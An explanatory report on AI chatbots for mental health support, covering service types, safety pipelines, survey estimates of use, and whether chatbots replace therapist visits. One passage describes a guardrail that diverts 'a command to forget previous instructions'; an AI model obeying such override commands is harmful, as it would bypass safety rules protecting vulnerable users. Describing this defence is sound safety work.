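# AI therapy and mental health support: whether it moves care away from professionals, and how users and clinicians judge it

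## What AI mental health services are and how they differ

AI mental health support is any use of a conversational AI system to discuss or manage emotional distress or a mental disorder, whether or not the product was designed for that. Examples include a student telling ChatGPT about a break-up, an office worker doing exercises in a therapy app, and a patient using an AI coach that their therapist has added between sessions. The software differs in each case, and so does the supervision, often greatly, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

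Researchers have not settled where the category begins or ends. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, point out that some chatbots may already deliver what formal definitions call therapy while denying it to avoid regulatory scrutiny, and that others may claim to offer therapy without delivering anything evidence-based. A product's label is therefore a poor guide. It is more useful to ask what produces the reply and whether a human professional ever sees the conversation. On that basis there are roughly four kinds of service:

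- scripted therapy apps
- therapy chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text
- general-purpose and companion chatbots that people use for support, although their makers did not build them as therapy
- AI services that a clinician supervises

### Human care and the terms that describe it

Human care means treatment by a human professional, whether in person or by video, phone or text. In-person care covers only face-to-face treatment. Many therapists now work by video, so a client can leave in-person care without leaving human care, for example by switching from office visits to video sessions with the same therapist. Replacing the therapist with a chatbot means leaving both kinds of care.

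Support from software and support from a person can look much alike on a phone. Wysa's *FAQs* describe an app where users type to an AI coach and, if they pay, to a trained professional in 30-minute live text sessions. Some users in India and the United States can have video sessions. Wysa does not present the sessions with professionals as treatment or as a replacement for face-to-face psychotherapy.

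Most therapy software draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that targets the thoughts and behaviours that maintain distress. A client who thinks "my coworkers don't like me" might write the thought down, look for the distortion in it, and work out a fairer version. Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot Health, which makes the Woebot app, argued on the company's website that CBT suits chatbots well because users examine their own thoughts, so the program does not have to understand everything perfectly.

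Therapeutic alliance is the bond between a client and a therapist, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Researchers measure it by questionnaire and now give versions of the same questionnaire to people who talk to chatbots. The usual measure of depression is the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where higher scores mean more severe symptoms. Researchers validated the PHQ-9 with fixed wording in a fixed order. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, warn that a chatbot that paraphrases the items or scatters them through a conversation may produce scores that don't match those from the standard version.

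### From scripts to language models

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot that people treated as a therapist, in the 1960s (*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* gives the year as 1966). It picked a keyword from the user's sentence and built a question around it, so if a user complained about their mother, it asked them to say more about her. The program did not understand what users wrote, but *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that they found it comforting, which surprised Weizenbaum. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that he argued against using chatbots to treat mental disorders.

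For decades afterwards, chatbots ran on if-then rules. Woebot, which launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, and Wysa added software that could classify what a user typed, but people still wrote the replies in advance. A reporter who tried both for Scientific American found that the prewritten replies kept the bots from responding erratically but made the chats feel "prescriptive and flat".

Language models compose each reply afresh, so they sound less flat than scripted programs, but what they will say can't be guaranteed in advance. Golden and Aboujaoude say the models can handle the long, emotional messages that used to overwhelm those programs. Wysa has since combined generative AI with its rule-based framework. Woebot Health tested a generative version in 2023, but in March 2024 it still told users that its writers wrote every reply in the public app.

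Woebot Health closed that app on 30 June 2025. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the reasons were the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirements for marketing authorization (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). Those requirements were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, which created another problem because the FDA had offered no guidance on how developers should test products based on LLMs. In 2021, the company's product for postpartum depression had received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale (HLTH, 2025, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*).

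Golden and Aboujaoude think the market's preference for generative systems was a second cause. This is plausible, but it is their interpretation, and Darcy's own explanation was about regulation and money. Neither explanation implies that scripted CBT had stopped helping people.

Other products have closed for different reasons or without a stated reason. Joe Braidwood shut down his AI therapy platform, Yara AI, after deciding it was too dangerous, Lazzaro reported in Fortune (*The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, 2025). Two more apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in April 2026. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, found in its risk assessment *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) that their users (more than 3 million by the companies' count) got no notice and no referral to other care, whereas a clinician who dropped patients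 that way would face a malpractice suit.

### What happens to a message

Woebot Health (2024) used the sample message "I'm worried my coworkers don't like me" to explain its app. Each kind of service processes the same message differently.

**Scripted apps.** In Woebot, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) compared the sentence with a list of known problems, such as relationships, sleep, money worries and symptoms of anxiety. It matched the sentence to anxiety and a relationship problem, and the app prompted the user to confirm whether that was right. The user's answer led to a conversation that trained writers had composed with clinicians. The app could send only sentences that people had written, but it could still send the wrong one.

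Another classifier checked for signs of danger. If it found any, the app offered a list of crisis lines and then exercises to use in the moment. Nobody at the company read the message in real time. Wysa also directs distressed users to crisis resources and keeps an SOS button on the screen. Its staff sometimes use anonymous messages to train the software, and users can choose to show their AI chats to their human coach, but neither arrangement involves a person in the conversation as it happens.

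**Therapy chatbots built on language models.** Here the developer has to build the limits around the model. Woebot Health's 2023 experiment shows one cautious way to do it. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, all of them company employees, randomly assigned 160 US adults to a scripted or a generative version for two weeks. In the generative version a message went through these steps:

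1. A classifier checked for concerning language. Anything it flagged never reached the language model, and the user got the option to view helplines.
2. A second model checked whether the message was on topic. Gibberish, or a command to forget previous instructions, sent the user back to the exercise.
3. The language model received the message along with rules written with clinicians' guidance, such as not to diagnose and not to give medical advice.
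4. The vendor's filter screened both the prompt and the reply for harmful content.
5. A last check looked at the format of the reply and searched it for banned words before the user saw it.

The team read all 2,207 generated replies afterwards and found that none broke its rules, though some were odd. When one user wrote only that they felt hungover, the bot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The trial excluded people with a suicide plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year, so it provides little evidence of how well the guardrails work for the users who need them most.

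Users judged that the generative version described their problem correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. Yet satisfaction was about the same in both groups, and both scored 3.9 out of 5 on the bond part of the alliance questionnaire. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* argues that the stiffness of scripted programs often hinders an alliance. This trial did not support that idea, but it was too small and too short to rule it out.

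Ash, from the American company Slingshot AI, gives its language model more freedom in what it writes, as do research prototypes such as Dartmouth College's Therabot. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Slingshot further trained a general language model on therapy data from partner organisations, and that its clinical team wrote example answers. The user's worry about coworkers goes straight to this model, which writes the reply and is also supposed to respond to any risk. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a separate classifier that checks the user's text in parallel for signs of suicide or self-harm, without access to what the model is writing. If it confirms a risk, the system shows a banner with crisis resources and, for up to five turns, monitors the model's output more closely. The conversation can continue under the banner, which makes sense when a user mentions a suicidal period long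 past, but it also means that the reply does not wait for a clinician.

**General-purpose and companion chatbots.** ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to messages about mental health with the same model they use for other tasks, such as drafting emails. Companion chatbots such as Replika are designed to sustain a personal relationship with the user. On character platforms such as Character.ai, users publish their own characters. One called "Licensed CBT Therapist" has reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats, according to Golden and Aboujaoude.

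A general-purpose chatbot doesn't follow a treatment plan, and its limits come from training and filters. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that the company trains ChatGPT to refuse to assist with self-harm, to acknowledge the user's feelings and to steer them towards help. Classifiers block replies that break the safety rules. A user who expresses suicidal intent is referred to the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom, but has to make the call themselves. This use is mostly unsupervised, and a user's therapist learns of it only if the user mentions it.

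Chatbots also reply differently from therapists. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave the same two scripted scenarios to 17 licensed therapists and to chatbots available in May 2024. The therapists asked for more detail roughly twice as often, while the chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions. These results are for an early generation of chatbots that is long out of date.

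**Clinician-supervised services.** Clinicians can supervise AI services in several ways. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a between-session coaching system that sends each message to two language models at once. One writes the coaching reply, and the other checks for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, partner violence and medical emergencies. A worry about coworkers would normally pass, and the client would get the reply without the therapist having approved it. If the safety model finds a heightened concern, the system pauses the chat, displays the 988 line and notifies the client's own therapist. The therapist is in effect on call, so the quality of the supervision depends on how well the safety model detects these risks.

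Alongside, a chatbot that American schools provide to students, alerts school staff when a student seems to be at risk, but the alerts can fail. In Common Sense Media's tests, it marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts as "Risk Level: None", which a counsellor could easily have missed. When the alert worked, a real person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes, a response that no consumer app in the assessment offered.

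Sonar, another service for schools, has a human coach in every conversation. The AI suggests replies, and the coach is responsible for each message sent. The coaches are trained but not licensed, and licensed clinicians monitor their work. A coach handles about 15 active conversations on average and sometimes 30 or more in an hour, so Common Sense Media's worry that coaches may come to approve the AI's suggestions without much thought seems fair. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) distinguishes systems with a "human in the loop" from autonomous ones, but the human may be responsible for every message, as at Sonar, or may only receive notifications.

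### How trials measure a benefit

Distress often eases with time, so a trial needs a comparison group. With a waitlist control, the comparison group gets the treatment only after the trial ends. This design shows whether people with the chatbot did better than people waiting for it, but not why, because the chatbot group also had attention and expected to get better. With an active control, the comparison group gets some other intervention during the trial, which is a harder test. Common Sense Media cites a comparison in which people who used ELIZA improved more than people who used a purpose-built AI chatbot. The newer chatbot might have looked successful if it had been compared with a waitlist.

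Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If the chatbot group finishes with an average PHQ-9 score of 10, the control group finishes with 13, and the standard deviation is 5, then d is 3 divided by 5, or 0.6. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

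An effect size (d) is weaker evidence that an app works when the study has no control group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults who used Ash, without a control group, and reported d = 0.93 for depression by week 10. That figure measures how far participants' scores moved from where they started. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and some of them would have improved without any app. A d of 0.93 from this study therefore doesn't show that Ash worked better than an app with a d of 0.6 in a controlled trial, because the two figures measure different things.

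## How many people use AI for mental health support

About one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for advice when they felt bad, and between one in ten and one in six American adults report something similar. These are the best available figures because they come from surveys that recruit people at random. Other published estimates range from about 3% to 70%, largely because they count different things.

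### Young people in the United States

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND published in JAMA Pediatrics, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. It found that 19.2% had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice, or about 8.2 million people nationwide. Of those users, 42.8% did so at least monthly, and most had told nobody about it.

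RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) uses the label "mental health advice" for what its survey described as advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed". The researchers used everyday words so that a 12-year-old could understand the question, but those words also cover many ordinary feelings. A teenager who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam counts the same as one who describes her depression to it every night.

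AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that RAND invited 1,727 members of its panel and 58.4% completed the survey. Weighting aligned the sample with the national population, but it can't fully make up for the people who didn't answer. The survey listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI as examples but had no question about which chatbot people had used. The 19.2% therefore includes users of general-purpose chatbots, companion chatbots and any therapy chatbots respondents had in mind.

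*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reported a figure of 13.1% from an earlier RAND survey of 1,058 people of the same ages. RAND describes the change as a rise of more than 40% in a year, but the earlier survey took place in February and March 2025, eight or nine months before the later one. The earlier question also left out "stressed" and asked about "generative AI" rather than chatbots, and some of the respondents came from another company's panel. Stress is so common that adding the word could account for part of the rise, though nobody has measured how much.

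The 40% rise may not reflect a rise in regular use. In early 2025, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in November. If we multiply each figure by the share of young people who had used AI this way at all, monthly users made up 8.6% of young people in the earlier survey and 8.2% in the later one, or about 3.5 million people both times. On these numbers, all the growth was among people who used it less than monthly. This is tentative because the earlier survey included only 112 users.

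The figure is lower when people are asked directly about emotional support. In a Pew Research Center report, 12% of U.S. teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*).

### American adults, and how wording changes the answer

Two surveys of American adults in early 2026 show how much estimates of AI use for mental health support depend on the question asked. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew from 17 to 23 February. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, began a survey of 1,343 adults on 24 February. Both samples represent the US adult population, and the surveys were too close together for a change in people's habits to explain the different results.

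Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots "for emotional support or advice", and those who did made up about 10% of all adults. KFF found that about 16% of adults had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing. The six-point gap is larger than the two surveys' margins of error combined (1.6 and 3 points).

A woman who asks Gemini for the symptoms of a panic attack would answer yes to KFF's survey question, which covers mental health information, but probably no to Pew's, which asks about support. A man who tells ChatGPT about his divorce every evening might answer yes to Pew and no to KFF if he doesn't think of his sadness as a mental health matter.

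The answers to KFF's follow-up questions fit this explanation. 11% of adults had used AI to look up symptoms or conditions, 11% to get advice or coping skills, and 9% to talk through their concerns as if with a companion. That 9% is close to Pew's 10%, so the two surveys roughly agree about how many people confide in a chatbot. KFF's total is higher because it also includes people who use AI more for looking up information.

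The denominator matters just as much. Only about half of American adults use chatbots, so the same answers to Pew's question can be reported as 10% of adults or 20% of chatbot users. A headline that gives the 20% figure without "of chatbot users" makes the rate among adults look twice as high as it is.

Estimates also depend on the time window. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* reports that 10% of respondents had used AI for "mental health/emotional concerns" in the past 30 days. Pew's figure for "ever" is also 10%, but the match is probably a coincidence, because a 30-day window should lower Gallup's rate while its question also covered gathering information, which raises it. RAND's November survey shows the effect of time without a change of wording: 19% of young people had ever sought advice from a chatbot, about 8% did so at least monthly,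 and only about 1% daily or almost daily.

Broader questions produce much higher rates. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 25% had used AI for advice on a personal matter, but that may include problems unrelated to mental health, such as a dispute with a landlord. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, counted people as "AI companion users" on the basis of seven uses, including amusement. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% had tried a companion app, although only 4% of adults told Pew that they used chatbots for companionship. People can try an app once without using it for company, and some of Verasight's respondents may have counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

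| Survey | US sample and date | What counted as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| West Health-Gallup | More than 5,500 adults, October to December 2025 | Information or advice on mental health or emotional concerns, past 30 days | 10% |
| KFF | 1,343 adults, February to March 2026 | Information or advice on mental health, past year | 16% |
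| YouGov | 1,082 people, April 2026 | Advice on a personal matter | 25% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Internet-using adults, May 2026 | Social, emotional or personal use, including amusement | 27% |
| Verasight | 1,000 adults, May 2026 | Ever using an AI companion app | 35% |

### Mental health apps and general-purpose chatbots

Most of these surveys don't separate products built for mental health from chatbots that people happen to use for it. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, did separate them in an online survey of 1,000 registered voters conducted between 10 and 15 December 2025 (Kwon, Draper and colleagues, 2026, *Survey Shows Widespread Use of Apps and Chatbots for Mental Health Support*). About 30% had used a self-guided digital tool for their mental health, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *3 in 10 adults turn to digital mental health tools*.

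Among those users, 60% had used a mental health app and 46% a general-purpose chatbot, with some using both. TechTarget's *Comfort, affordability top drivers of digital mental health tool use* reports that only 35% had used a tool that a healthcare provider recommended or prescribed. Of everyone surveyed, about 18% had used apps, 14% general-purpose chatbots and 10% tools that a provider recommended or prescribed. The survey doesn't show how many of the recommended tools used AI.

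Most AI mental health support in the United States seems to come from general-purpose chatbots. In West Health-Gallup's *AI tools used*, only 2% of respondents had ever used a "mental health AI chatbot or app", with Wysa and Replika given as examples, while 51% had used a general tool such as ChatGPT. Some people may not realise that their app uses AI, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The 60% figure doesn't show that purpose-built AI products are ahead, because it would also count mental health apps without AI, such as meditation timers and mood diaries.

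### Why published estimates run from 3% to 70%

The range of 3% to 70% comes from Bodner and colleagues, who reviewed surveys conducted between January 2024 and April 2026. Neither end measures how many people use AI for support. The 3% is a share of conversations with Claude, from an Anthropic study, rather than a share of people. The 70% seems to come from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers. The review's table shows that only 12% of those teenagers used AI for emotional or mental health support, so the 70% presumably includes teenagers who had tried an AI companion for any reason.

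The review puts the share of AI users who use it for mental health support at about 27%. But that average includes rates such as KFF's 16% and RAND's 13.1%, which are shares of everyone surveyed, including people who don't use AI. For the United States, Pew's 20% of chatbot users is a better guide because it comes from a single large random sample with a clear question.

Two papers report different figures from the same small Australian study. Bodner and colleagues report that 47% of its 107 community members used AI for therapy, whereas *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* gives its adoption rate as 28%. Most likely, 28% had used AI, and 47% of those users, not of the whole sample, had used it as a therapist. That would be about 13% of the sample, or 14 people.

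Wording can also change the result within a single survey. The review includes a 2025 survey of 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17, in which 23% used chatbots to get advice but only 3% used them for emotional help or therapy. Far more people will say they asked a chatbot what to do about a friend than will call the same conversation therapy.

How researchers find their respondents probably matters at least as much. They draw a probability sample by choosing people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses. Volunteer panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys online, often for money, and are likely more comfortable with chatbots than the average person. One company in the review polled 3,680 people inside its own app, 80% of them from Generation Z.

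Bodner and colleagues found an average rate of use of 19% in polls that verified who was answering, compared with 35.8% in polls with no reported verification. They cite research suggesting that AI bots may write 30% to 50% of the responses in unverified online surveys. The comparison is crude because the two groups of polls also asked different questions, but a lower rate in verified polls is what one would expect if bots inflate the results.

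Even surveys described as nationally representative produce very different estimates. The review lists two from December 2025, a few days apart. One, from George Mason University, found that 53.6% of 507 adults used AI to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. For the other, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, the review gives 15%. Ueda (2025), in *Is AI Replacing Human Mental Health Professionals?*, reports that nearly 35% of the American adults she surveyed used AI for mental health concerns more than once a week. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's figure of 10% who ever use it for support.

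### What company usage logs can show

AI companies' logs record what people type, so they don't rely on users' memories. For the study behind the 3% figure, Anthropic's researchers searched 4.5 million conversations with Claude for words and phrases that marked a conversation as "affective". They counted 131,484, or 2.9%. This broad category included coaching, companionship and relationship advice, as well as conversations that resembled psychotherapy.

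A small share of conversations can involve many people, because most users talk to a chatbot about many things. Suppose 100 users each have 20 conversations in a month, and 2.9% of those 2,000 conversations are emotional. The 58 emotional conversations could come from 58 people who had one each, or from three people who talked about almost nothing else. The same 2.9% could therefore involve anywhere from 3% to 58% of users. On a service with 100 million users, even 3% would be 3 million people.

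Estimating the number of people, rather than conversations, would require a company to publish how many separate users had at least one such conversation in a given period. Even then, the result would apply only to that company's product. Claude is a poor stand-in for chatbots in general, since Gottfried and colleagues report that 6% of American adults use it and 44% use ChatGPT.

In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users, comparing 2,333 especially frequent users with 1,743 average ones. Bodner and colleagues report only that at least 5% of the frequent users and at most 12% of the average users sought support. These figures suggest that only a minority of average users sought support, but they don't show which group did so more.

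In Pew's survey, emotional support ranked eighth among nine uses of AI, ahead of only companionship. A well-known 2025 article in Harvard Business Review ranked mental health support first, but it relied on Reddit posts, and people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a crisis than about one that helped them with a spreadsheet.

### Other countries

In the United Kingdom, the charity Mental Health UK commissioned a poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in October and November 2025. It found that 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. A Canadian survey of 4,666 adults in August 2025, also in the review by Bodner and colleagues, found that only 10% had done so.

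The British figure for confiding in a chatbot is nearly four times the Canadian one, but this doesn't establish that Britons are that much more likely to do so. Differences in wording and recruitment can produce gaps that large within one country, as the American surveys show. The Canadian figure matches Pew's for the United States, which makes it somewhat easier to believe, although the two surveys may have asked different questions.

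Figures from elsewhere are weaker. In a survey of more than 10,000 consumers in ten countries, 54% reported using AI for emotional or wellbeing purposes. In China, nearly half of the young people who answered a survey on a social platform had discussed their mental health with a chatbot, according to *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*. In India, a web survey of 506 people reported that 88% of students turn to AI in times of stress. In northern Jordan, 19.9% of 176 nursing students had used AI-driven support. People in several countries use AI this way, but these figures can't be used to rank the countries.

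### Who uses it most

**Age.** Younger adults use AI for support far more than older ones in nearly every survey. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share at 20% for ages 18 to 29, 13% for ages 30 to 49, 4% for ages 50 to 64 and 2% for those 65 and over. KFF asked a broader question and found higher rates but the same pattern, from 28% of adults under 30 to 8% of those 50 and older. Use also rises through adolescence. In RAND's November survey, the odds of having used a chatbot for advice were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at ages 12 to 14. In Britain, use was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 64%, according to Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*.

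**Sex.** American men use chatbots more often than women overall, but women are slightly more likely to use them for emotional support. The difference is larger among young people. RAND found that the odds of using chatbots for emotional support were 2.1 times as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men. With an overall rate of 19.2%, that corresponds to roughly 25% of females and 14% of males. RAND's earlier survey found no significant difference between the sexes.

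In the British poll, more men (42%) than women (33%) reported using AI for mental health support. Mental Health UK suggests that AI may be reaching men who would not otherwise seek help. That could be true in Britain, but a single poll is weak evidence for it when the American surveys found the opposite pattern.

KFF found that 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental health information or advice, compared with 12% of White adults. The rate was 30% among people without health insurance and 14% among those with it. These groups overlap, since younger and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured, so the separate effect of race is unclear. RAND found that, among young people who used chatbots for advice, Black users had more than five times the odds of White users of doing so at least monthly. The size of that difference is very uncertain, with a plausible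 range of 1.4 to 20.7 times the odds.

In the Bipartisan Policy Center's survey, 38% of respondents in cities used digital tools of any kind, compared with 28% in rural areas and 24% in suburbs. Rural areas are often short of therapists, but TechTarget notes that broadband and cost are also problems there.

People who already have mental health problems probably use AI for support more than others do, but the evidence is indirect. In RAND's November survey, young people who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for advice. In an online sample of 499 American adults with a mental health condition, 49% of those who used language models did so for support, well above Pew's figure of 20% for chatbot users in general. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a Dutch study of 771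 adults with a current or past condition, found that 38% had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints. Bodner and colleagues say good data are still missing for people with diagnosed mental illness and for older adults.

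## Whether AI use replaces or adds to visits with professionals

In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and found that people who saw a therapist less often after they started using AI for support outnumbered those who saw one more often by about two to one. This may not mean that chatbots are replacing therapists, because most of the people with fewer visits were no longer in treatment, and some of them may have finished it.

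### What it means to replace a visit

AI use can affect someone's contact with professionals in several ways:

- It can replace a visit. A man who would have booked a therapist after his divorce talks to ChatGPT instead and never books.
- It can delay a visit. The same man does book, but six months later than he otherwise would have.
- It can lead to a visit. A woman describes her symptoms to a chatbot, it suggests that she see someone, and she does. (The NHS self-referral chatbot, which the next section covers, exists for this purpose.)
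- It can accompany visits. A client goes to therapy every week as before and does exercises with a chatbot in between.
- It can serve someone who would have had no care, such as a student who can't afford a therapist and would have told nobody.

Substitution means that a person sees a professional less than they would have without the AI service. Only the man who never books is a clear case. The comparison is with the visits he would otherwise have made that year, not with his visits the year before. If V₁ is the number of visits someone makes in a year with the AI service, and V₀ is the number they would have made in the same year without it, the effect of the service is V₁ − V₀, and a negative number means substitution. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same person, so researchers have to estimate V₀ from similar people who don't use AI.

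Comparing a person's visits before and after they started using AI can overstate or understate how many visits it replaced. Suppose a client had 20 sessions last year, started using a chatbot in January and had 5 sessions this year. If she and her therapist had always planned to finish in March, she would have had 5 sessions without the chatbot too, so it didn't replace any. Another client had no sessions in either year, but if he would have gone back to therapy after losing his job and talked to ChatGPT instead, the chatbot did replace visits.

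Delayed visits are harder to classify. A six-month delay would appear as a lost visit in a six-month study but might not show up in a two-year one. The delay can still do harm if the person gets worse in the meantime.

*Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of how people come to trust AI with their emotions, argues that informal use of AI is "neither a substitute for nor incompatible with psychotherapy". That may be right about what each can do, but people can still give up therapy for AI even if AI is not as good.

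Heavy use of AI does not show that it is replacing professionals. Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* reports a survey in which 48.7% of the people who used AI and had mental health challenges turned to major language models for therapeutic support. ChatGPT may well be the largest provider by number of conversations, but that number doesn't show how many users would otherwise have seen a therapist. If a million people talk to it about their anxiety, therapists lose 100,000 clients if a tenth of those people would otherwise have seen one, and no clients if none would have.

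### The Syracuse University survey

Ueda's team at Syracuse University surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 between 24 and 27 October 2025. They came from a commercial online panel, with quotas for sex, age, race and ethnicity, so they were not a random sample. The invitation described a survey about seeking help for mental health and did not mention AI, so it should not have especially attracted AI enthusiasts. Still, 35% of respondents used AI for support at least weekly, far above the rates in random samples, so the survey is better for comparing groups than for estimating national totals.

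At the time of the survey, 22% of respondents were seeing a mental health professional, 48% had seen one only in the past, and 30% never had. The counts in the paper imply that 43% of current clients used AI for support at least weekly, compared with 39% of former clients and 24% of people who had never seen a professional. Four in five of the weekly AI users had seen a professional at some point, so AI was not mainly reaching people new to care in this sample, although people who have been in therapy probably also have more to discuss.

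In the survey, AI users who had ever seen a professional also reported whether their visits had changed since they began using AI. Of the 511 who answered, 145 (28.4%) saw professionals less often, 293 (57.3%) about as often and 73 (14.3%) more often. People could answer "less" even if AI had nothing to do with the change.

It is hard to know whether 28% is high, because the survey did not ask people who don't use AI how their visits had changed. Therapy usually ends at some point, so some people would have cut down anyway. If 28% of similar people who didn't use a chatbot also cut down over the same period, and 14% went more often, then AI made no difference overall.

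The question also left out the 127 weekly AI users who had never seen a professional. Some of them might never have had any help without AI, but others may have used it instead of making a first appointment, and the survey could not detect this substitution.

### Current clients, former clients and heavy users

The overall figures conceal large differences between groups:

| AI users who had ever seen a professional | Number | More visits | Same | Fewer visits |
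|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 511 | 14.3% | 57.3% | 28.4% |
| Current clients | 172 | 25.6% | 58.7% | 15.7% |
| Former clients | 339 | 8.6% | 56.6% | 34.8% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 12.0% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 14.7% | 61.2% | 24.1% |

Among current clients, 44 people reported more visits and 27 reported fewer. Among former clients, 29 reported more and 118 reported fewer. Former clients made up two thirds of the people who answered but 81% of those who reported fewer visits (118 of 145).

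The survey data don't show that AI adds to therapy for current clients and replaces it for former ones, because the survey recorded who was in therapy after AI use could already have influenced whether they were. Anyone who gave up therapy for a chatbot would be counted as a former client, and anyone who returned to therapy on a chatbot's advice and stayed would be counted as a current one.

Suppose 100 therapy clients start using a chatbot. A year later, 15 go to therapy more often, 55 go as often as before, and 30 have left. A survey would show that 21% of the 70 current clients go more often and none go less, while all 30 former clients go less. The results would be the same whether all 30 had recovered and finished therapy as planned or had quit because they preferred the chatbot.

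If AI caused every reported decline, it reduced visits for 145 people, or 8% of the whole sample. If the 118 former clients among them all left for other reasons, only the 27 current clients who go less often remain, or 1.5% of the sample. Some of those 27 may also have been spacing out their sessions as treatment ended.

The true figure could also be higher than 8%. People who answered "about the same" may still have used AI in place of visits they would otherwise have made, like the man who would have gone back to therapy after losing his job. Many of the 192 former clients who gave that answer had probably left therapy before they used a chatbot, so they had no visits to cut. If so, among people who were in therapy when they started using AI, the share who now go less for any reason must be higher than 28%.

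If recovery explained most of the declines in visits, declines should be more common among people without symptoms. The difference was small, with 30.5% of AI users without moderate or severe symptoms of depression or anxiety reporting fewer visits, compared with 26.0% of those with such symptoms. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. There was no clear pattern by household income either. The share with fewer visits was 25% among people with incomes below $40,000, 34% between $75,000 and $124,000, and 22% at $125,000 or more. The poorest users may have had less therapy to drop, which could explain why they didn't report the most declines.

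The result for heavy users is more worrying. Half of them reported fewer visits, about twice the rate among other AI users. Ueda and colleagues counted people as heavy users if they discussed their mental health with AI every day, or for at least 30 minutes on five or six days a week, or for at least an hour on three or four days a week. With only 83 heavy users, the true share could be from about 40% to 61%, but the gap between the groups is too large to attribute to chance.

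We would expect a gap like this if chatbots were replacing therapists, but also if people used chatbots more after losing access to a therapist. For example, someone who occasionally asks ChatGPT for advice might start talking to it for an hour every night after a change in her insurance forces her to stop seeing her therapist. She would then be a heavy user with fewer visits, even though her chatbot use didn't cause her to stop therapy.

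Heavy users deserve attention whichever explanation is right. People who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, and heavy users were the only group that rated AI about as highly as human professionals for general mental health concerns. Reassuringly, AI users with suicidal thoughts were about as likely to report fewer visits (30%) as those without (28%).

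### What users would have done otherwise

A survey can better estimate whether AI replaces visits by asking people whether they would otherwise have gone. In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup asked Americans whether, because of what AI told them, they "did not go see a healthcare provider" they "otherwise would have seen". *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese, 2026) reports that 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information said yes.

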